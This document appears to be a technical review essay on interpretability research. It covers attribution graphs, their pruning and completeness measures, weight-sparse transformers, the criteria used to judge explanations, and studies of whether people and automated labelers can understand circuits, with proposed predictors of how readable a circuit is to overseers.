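The raw attribution graph has four kinds of node: the prompt's tokens, the active features, the likely next tokens, and error nodes, which represent activity that the features do not reconstruct. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, a prompt of about ten tokens produces about 2,350 active features. An edge's strength is the activity of its source feature multiplied by the weight of the connection. The strengths of the edges into a feature add up to its total input, which determines how active it is.

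To prune such a graph, Ameisen and colleagues first work out how much each node influences the output. They ignore the signs of the edges and rescale them so that the inputs to each node add up to 1. The strength of a path is the product of its edges, and a node's influence is the total strength of all the paths from it to the output. If A is the matrix of rescaled edges and I is the identity matrix, these totals are entries of

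B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

where A covers paths of one step, A² paths of two steps, and so on. Suppose "say Austin" features provide half of the output's input, and "Texas" features provide 60% of the input to "say Austin". This path gives "Texas" an influence of 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. If "Texas" also has a direct edge of 0.1 to the output, its influence is 0.4.

By default, the researchers keep the most influential nodes, which together account for about 80% of the total influence, and then the edges that account for about 98% of what remains. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and one in 500 edges. For the Dallas prompt, that would still be more than 200 nodes.

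Lindsey and colleagues then read texts that activate the remaining features, labelled the features, and grouped those with similar roles into boxes. In the finished diagram, "Dallas" leads to "Texas", "capital" leads to "say a capital", and both lead to "say Austin". The model seems to work out the state first and then its capital, and also to use a shortcut that skips the state.

The researchers chose the boxes in the diagram before testing them on the model. Suppressing "Dallas" weakened "Texas" but left "say a capital" almost unchanged, and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing "say a capital" led to answers that weren't capitals. When the researchers replaced the "Texas" features with "California" features, taken from the same question about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". A reader could probably have predicted all of these results from the diagram, which is a good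 sign, but the experiment didn't test any readers.

### What the short version leaves out

Even before pruning, a circuit lacks some information an overseer might need. Error nodes have no inputs, so a reader can't trace an answer back beyond them. Ameisen and colleagues describe a model refusing a prompt that asked for malware in scrambled spelling. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so a reader could see features for refusal but not what had activated them. The prompt was unlike most of the transcoder's training text, and overseers are likely to want explanations for unusual prompts in particular.

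The method also takes the model's attention as given, so its graphs show what information attention heads moved between tokens but not why they moved it. For a multiple-choice question about the year in which World War II ended, the graph traces the answer "B" to a feature that is active just after the correct option's letter, but it doesn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct. Ameisen and colleagues call their graphs "essentially useless" in such cases. This graph is also fairly simple, so a reader who judged it by size would think it was a good one.

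Researchers can measure some of these gaps. Completeness gives partial credit for each important node whose inputs are mostly features, and it falls as researchers prune a graph. A stricter measure, the replacement score, is the share of the influence on the output that a reader can trace all the way back to the prompt. For the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", graphs from two kinds of transcoder had almost the same completeness (0.80 and 0.78) but replacement scores of 0.61 and 0.37.

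Neither measure establishes that the model works the way the graph depicts. For a single prompt, the researchers add the reconstruction errors back as constants and keep attention fixed, which guarantees that the graph reproduces the model's answer. Without the added constants, their largest transcoder for an 18-layer research model matched the model's next token on about half of the test prompts. The test used only prompts that the model got right with less than 80% confidence, so they were harder than average.

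Interventions are a better test, but some are easy to pass. With attention fixed, suppressing a feature is almost certain to weaken the features it feeds directly, because the researchers calculated the edge between them from the same weights. Effects further along the chain and on the answer are more informative. The researchers also choose the range of layers in which suppression works best, and they often have to push features well below zero. In the "DAG" example, suppressing the box for "say A as the second letter" at the usual strength barely affected the answer, and they saw an effect only at five times that strength.

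Across 20 prompts, the influence of one feature on another in the graph had a fairly good rank correlation (0.72) with the effect of switching the first feature off. But when Ameisen and colleagues compared whole patterns of activity, the graph's version of the model stayed close to the real model for about one layer after a change and then diverged. An overseer therefore has more reason to trust a claim about neighbouring features than one about a long chain of them.

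The published diagrams are also drawn from the successful cases. Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even the successful graphs cover only a small fraction of what the model does. They could choose which prompts to present, but an overseer usually has to explain the output that caused concern.

### Training models to have smaller circuits

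Researchers can also train the model so that its explanation needs less pruning. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained small models on Python code and set all but the largest weights to zero after every training step. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 remained nonzero.

They then gave the models 20 simple tasks, each with two possible next tokens. In one, the model had to close a string with a single or double quotation mark to match the opening one. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that could reach a set level of performance while they held every other part of the model at its average activity. The circuits in a sparse model had about one-sixteenth as many edges as those in a dense model that predicted code equally well.

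Gao and colleagues call size "only a proxy for interpretability", so they also read three circuits that looked simple, spending about a researcher-day on each. The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 edges. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, another distinguishes single from double, and an attention head carries that distinction to the end of the string. A day seems long for a circuit this small, even though it included removing leftover parts and testing the descriptions. An outside reader with a finished diagram would need less time, but would know less about the model than the people who built it.

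Their best evidence of understanding comes from another circuit, which decides whether to close a list with one bracket or two. It averages a signal for open brackets over the whole text. The researchers reasoned that a longer list would dilute the average, and the model did fail on long lists. Dense models of similar ability failed in the same way. The researchers used the circuit to predict a mistake before seeing it, which is close to what an overseer would want to do. The simplified circuit has only 7 nodes and 4 edges, which probably helped. But success with one small circuit can't show how well they would have done with a circuit 16 times larger.

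The circuits are also specific to their tasks. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) set the harder test of describing when a single weight matters anywhere in the training data. They removed the weight, found where the model's predictions changed most, and had a language model write short rules for those places, such as one that picks out words directly after a quotation mark. A rule passed if restoring the weight only where the rule applied recovered at least 75% of the lost performance, and restoring it everywhere else recovered no more than 25%. They rejected rules that applied to more than half of the text as too vague.

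| Model | Passed on the text used to write the rule | Passed reliably on new text |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse, Python code | 37.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse, simple stories | 21.4% | 9.6% |
| Dense, simple stories | 13.2% | 1.5% |
| Dense, general text (Pythia-70m) | 12.0% | 0.4% |

All figures are for nonzero weights. The two models trained on simple stories are the fairest comparison, because their designs differ only in sparsity. On new text, the sparse model had about six times as many weights with a reliable rule as the dense one. The gap was much smaller on the original text, where even the dense models seemed to have a fair number of interpretable weights, so testing on new text was important.

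A language model wrote these rules, and a program, not a person, scored them by their effect on the predictions of the model being studied. A rule that merely sounds plausible is unlikely to score well, but a rule can pass even if it's a list of tokens that a person would struggle to remember. Each rule also describes when a weight matters, but not what the weight does then. Even in the best model, 85% of the weights had no reliable rule. A person can understand a connection's role in one task without being able to say what it does elsewhere. Similarly, only some nodes in the circuit for quotation marks kept a single meaning across all the training text.

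Gao and colleagues say weight-sparse models are very inefficient to train and run, and are unlikely ever to match the most capable models. In *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) instead gave existing models extra training that removes attention connections between tokens as long as the model's prediction error stays below a limit. The older model GPT-2 kept 0.22% of these connections, and OLMo-7B, which has 7 billion parameters, kept 0.44%. A GPT-2 attention head has 2,080 possible connections in a 64-token text, so about five were left on average.

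Draye and colleagues then looked for circuits that accounted for 90% of a model's preference for the right answer. In the sparse models, these circuits needed up to four times fewer attention heads and up to 100 times fewer edges. This could help with the gap in attribution graphs, because a reader has fewer heads to consider behind each edge. But the evidence that these circuits are easier to understand is, again, that they are smaller. An overseer would also be learning about the retrained model, which predicts text almost as well as the original but may compute its answers differently.

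### Short descriptions and simple computations

These studies all measure simplicity by counting parts, but "simple" can mean other things. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) draw on the philosophy of science to list the virtues of a good explanation, including three kinds of simplicity. Parsimony is the number of entities in the explanation, conciseness is its description length in bits, and complexity is the length of the shortest program that could generate it. A circuit that repeats one small pattern a thousand times does badly on parsimony but well on complexity, and a person who had noticed the pattern would probably consider the circuit simple.

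Ayonrinde and Jaburi warn that parsimony depends on what one counts as an entity, and that a very complicated entity counts the same as a trivial one. Diagrams that group features into boxes have this problem. In the "DAG" diagram, the box for saying D first contains six features and the box for saying A second contains only one, but each box counts as one item.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi rank two other virtues alongside simplicity for choosing between explanations. An explanation is fruitful if it predicts data that nobody had when it was proposed, as the explanation of the bracket circuit did. It is hard to vary if no small edit gives a better balance of accuracy and complexity. They also mention a case in which two teams explained how models did the same algorithmic task, and both explanations seemed valid although they contradicted each other. Counting the parts would not have settled which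 explanation was right, but virtues like these could help in such cases.

The framework is meant to pick out explanations that are likely to be true, though people may find a true explanation hard to follow. Fruitfulness comes closest to a test of understanding, but it depends on someone using the explanation to make a prediction. The researchers who found the bracket circuit made their prediction after a day's study, and an overseer with ten minutes might not be able to.

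A similar problem arises for weights. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) divide a small language model's weights into parts that add up to the original. They want each input to need as few parts as possible, and they want each part to be simple. Without the simplicity requirement, the whole model could count as a single part. Every input would then need only one part, but the explanation would be useless to a reader.

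Some researchers hold that interpretability demands a minimal description length, but ask "of what kind of description?" Their method shows why this is hard to answer. It divides a network's weights into parts, each a matrix built from two lists of numbers. A part with 768 rows and 768 columns takes 1,536 numbers to describe, whether it detects quotation marks or does something nobody can put into words. A short description of the weights is therefore only a proxy for a simple computation, just as a low L0 (a small number of active features) is only a proxy for readable features.

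Bushnaq and colleagues also check more strictly that the parts left out of a circuit don't matter. Gao and colleagues switched off everything outside a circuit at once. If two discarded parts cancel each other out, removing both changes nothing, so this test would miss that removing only one could change the answer. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore search for the combination of discarded parts whose removal does the most damage, and train the parts to withstand it. If a circuit passes this test, an overseer has better grounds for ignoring what isn't in it.

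### Who has read the results

Researchers have tested some of the tools and labels that go into circuits, mostly in small studies. In *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini (2026) gave five PhD students half an hour with SAEfarer, a tool for examining the features of a model that sorts news articles by topic. All five students worked on interpretability or explainability and knew about sparse autoencoders. SAEfarer shows one feature at a time, with example texts and the mistakes the model makes when the feature is active.

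The students generally liked the tool but wanted it to show more. Most wanted to see every feature active on a given text, and some wanted to find features that are active together. They also commonly asked to see the whole article instead of a snippet. Only 8 of the SAE's 6,144 features were active on each token, but some participants still complained that its features were hard to interpret. The study relied on interviews and did not measure understanding, so it can't show whether the additions would have helped. The requests are still a reason not to assume that experts want the shortest possible display.

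In *Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers*, Ding, Ma and colleagues (2026) made a larger effort to check labels. They traced how image models recognise abstract concepts, such as "angry", through concrete ones, such as fire. A language model labelled the concrete concepts in each icon, and people then checked the labels. Of the ten concrete concepts listed for each icon, people found an average of 0.68 missing from the picture, compared with 8.36 when the list came from a different icon. They rated the match between icon and abstract concept at 3.86 out of 5, compared with 1.85 for random pairs.

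This check supports the labels on the icons, and labeling is an earlier step than reading a circuit. Ding and colleagues label features by correlation, then drop any label whose concept is absent from the image. A feature that responds to both red things and circles is labeled "red" if the image has no circle. That makes a single diagram easier to read, but a reader who expects the feature to mean "red" in the next image could be wrong.

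Labelling the circuit in one attribution graph by hand takes a researcher one to two hours, according to *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (Patel, Zhang and Hu, 2026). The paper had GPT-5 mini group and label the features instead, which cost about five cents for a small graph. In 97 of 100 questions like the one about Dallas, the model found a group for the intermediate step, such as "Texas".

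The program's groups were also compared with human ones on 15 graphs. The language model was given a group's description and had to pick out the one feature, among ten, that belonged to the group. It succeeded for 66.6% of the human groups and 80.8% of automated groups of similar size. On a test with texts instead of features, it scored about 82% for both kinds of group. But the human annotators could see how features were connected in the graph, while the program and the test used only descriptions of single features. A group based on a shared role in the circuit would therefore score worse on this test even if it helped a reader more. On arithmetic, the automated labels were too coarse to capture what the features were known to do.

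In *ADAG*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) had a language model describe what activates a group of features and how the group affects the next token. They tested the descriptions on eight groups from the Dallas circuit in another model, Llama 3.1 8B. Each description's score is the correlation between the group's real behaviour and the behaviour a language model predicted from the description.

| What the description has to predict | Human labels | Automated labels |
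|---|---|---|
| Which tokens in the prompt drive the group | 0.779 | 0.774 |
| Which next tokens the group favours | 0.648 | 0.812 |

The automated descriptions had an advantage because the pipeline generated several for each group and kept the highest-scoring one. The lower human score for effects is still informative. A label such as "state" describes what a group responds to but gives little information about what it does next, which an overseer needs to know to predict the effect of a change.

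Automated explainers can also identify a circuit's overall task without accurately describing its components. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 84 small circuits whose workings were known because each had started as a short program. The agents ran experiments on every component and then described it. The best agent identified the circuit's task in 83% of cases, but its descriptions of the components averaged only 0.59 on a scale from 0 to 1. It had seen examples of the circuit's inputs and outputs, and may have worked out the task from those. Two people scored a sample of the explanations and largely agreed with the automated judges, so the scoring is probably sound.

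### Seven candidate predictors

No experiment cited above varied a circuit's size and measured how well people understood it. The table therefore pairs properties of circuits with the closest evidence from studies of people, which used other kinds of explanation.

| Property | How to measure it | Nearest evidence about people |
|---|---|---|
| Nodes | Features or boxes left after pruning | With more concepts on the screen, people took longer and recognised a smaller share of them |
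| Edges | Connections left after pruning | None that separates edges from nodes |
| Path length | Steps from the prompt to the output | People were usually slower when they had to go deeper into a classification tree |
| Interactions | Effect of changing features together, compared with one at a time | Accuracy fell from 84% to 72% between three-way and four-way interactions |
| Label accuracy | How well someone can predict a feature from its label | People who named a feature correctly often misjudged when it would be active |
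| Unexplained share | Influence from error nodes and pruned nodes | People predicted a classifier far better when the five neurons they saw covered more of its decision |
| Reuse | Number of prompts on which the same features play the same role | Chess masters remembered far more of positions with familiar patterns |

The number of nodes is the easiest property to count and manipulate. When Patel and colleagues let their program sort all the features in a graph instead of the top 50, the average number of features it grouped rose from 27 to 208, but the average number of groups rose only from 7.1 to 8.3, so both versions would look about equally short. The larger groups did no worse on the automated tests, so a reader may lose little by grouping, but someone who opened a group would find 26 features instead of 4.

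Gao and colleagues mainly measure circuits by their edges. A reasonable argument for this is that a pruned attribution graph often has around a hundred edges per node, so a person could be able to read all the nodes but not all the connections. However, most readers will never follow most of the edges.

Path length is a closer measure of how many steps a reader takes. Ameisen and colleagues assume that shorter paths are easier to understand, and count them as a major advantage of cross-layer transcoders. On one prompt, the average path was 2.3 steps long with a cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with separate transcoders for each layer. On an analogy about Copenhagen and Denmark, the separate transcoders produced a chain of seven features that all meant "Copenhagen", which the cross-layer transcoder merged into the first layer. But the separate transcoders also showed "Copenhagen" and "Denmark"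 features strengthening each other from layer to layer, which the merged graph omits. If the model really works that way, the shorter path is easier to read but describes the model less accurately.

Interactions between features are easy to overlook because the edges into a feature add up, but they do so only for the prompt in question. If a change pushes a feature's input below its threshold, the feature switches off and stops contributing. Adding up the edges then predicts the effect of the change poorly, so a reader has to consider several features together. A small graph with many features near their thresholds could be harder to use for prediction than a larger one without them.

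The more features a path has, the more likely a reader is to have at least one label wrong. If each label is right 90% of the time and errors are independent, a reader will have every label right on 81% of paths with two features, but on only 48% of paths with seven. Ameisen and colleagues mislabeled features even in arithmetic, where they could check a feature on every possible sum. From example texts alone, they labeled a feature "a sum ending in 5" when it was actually for "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9". They expect the problem to be worse for features related to refusal, which can't be checked against known answers.

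Longer example texts might prevent some of these errors. Arora and colleagues found that the eight preceding tokens were enough to account for a neuron's activity only in the first three layers of Llama. A short snippet may therefore leave out the words that matter, as the students who used SAEfarer suspected.

The share left unexplained has the most direct support of the seven properties, because the experiment with five neurons kept the length of the explanation the same. If the result carries over from image classifiers to language models, pruning a graph from 236 nodes to 27 could make it worse for predicting what the model does, even though it's much quicker to read.

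Feature reuse matters to an overseer who reads more than one graph. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. Each "say 'during'" feature covered only some of the prompts, and features became more specific as the transcoder grew. An overseer would have to learn several features for what looks like one idea, and could not rely on having seen them before. The weight-sparse circuits do better, since each one covers every example of its task. For an overseer who will reuse a circuit many times, one with this coverage could be the better choice even if it has twice as many nodes.

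An experiment could start with the acronym graph that Ameisen and colleagues published at 27, 55, 137 and 236 nodes. Researchers could show each version to a different group, ask people to predict the model's answer after a feature is suppressed, and compare their predictions with those of people who saw only the prompt. But the smaller versions also explain less, so it would be hard to separate the effect of a graph's size from the effect of how much it explains. The 84 circuits with known workings, which have from 1 to 10 components, would be better for this. Researchers could add irrelevant parts to make a diagram longer, or replace a necessary part with an irrelevant one to keep the length the same.
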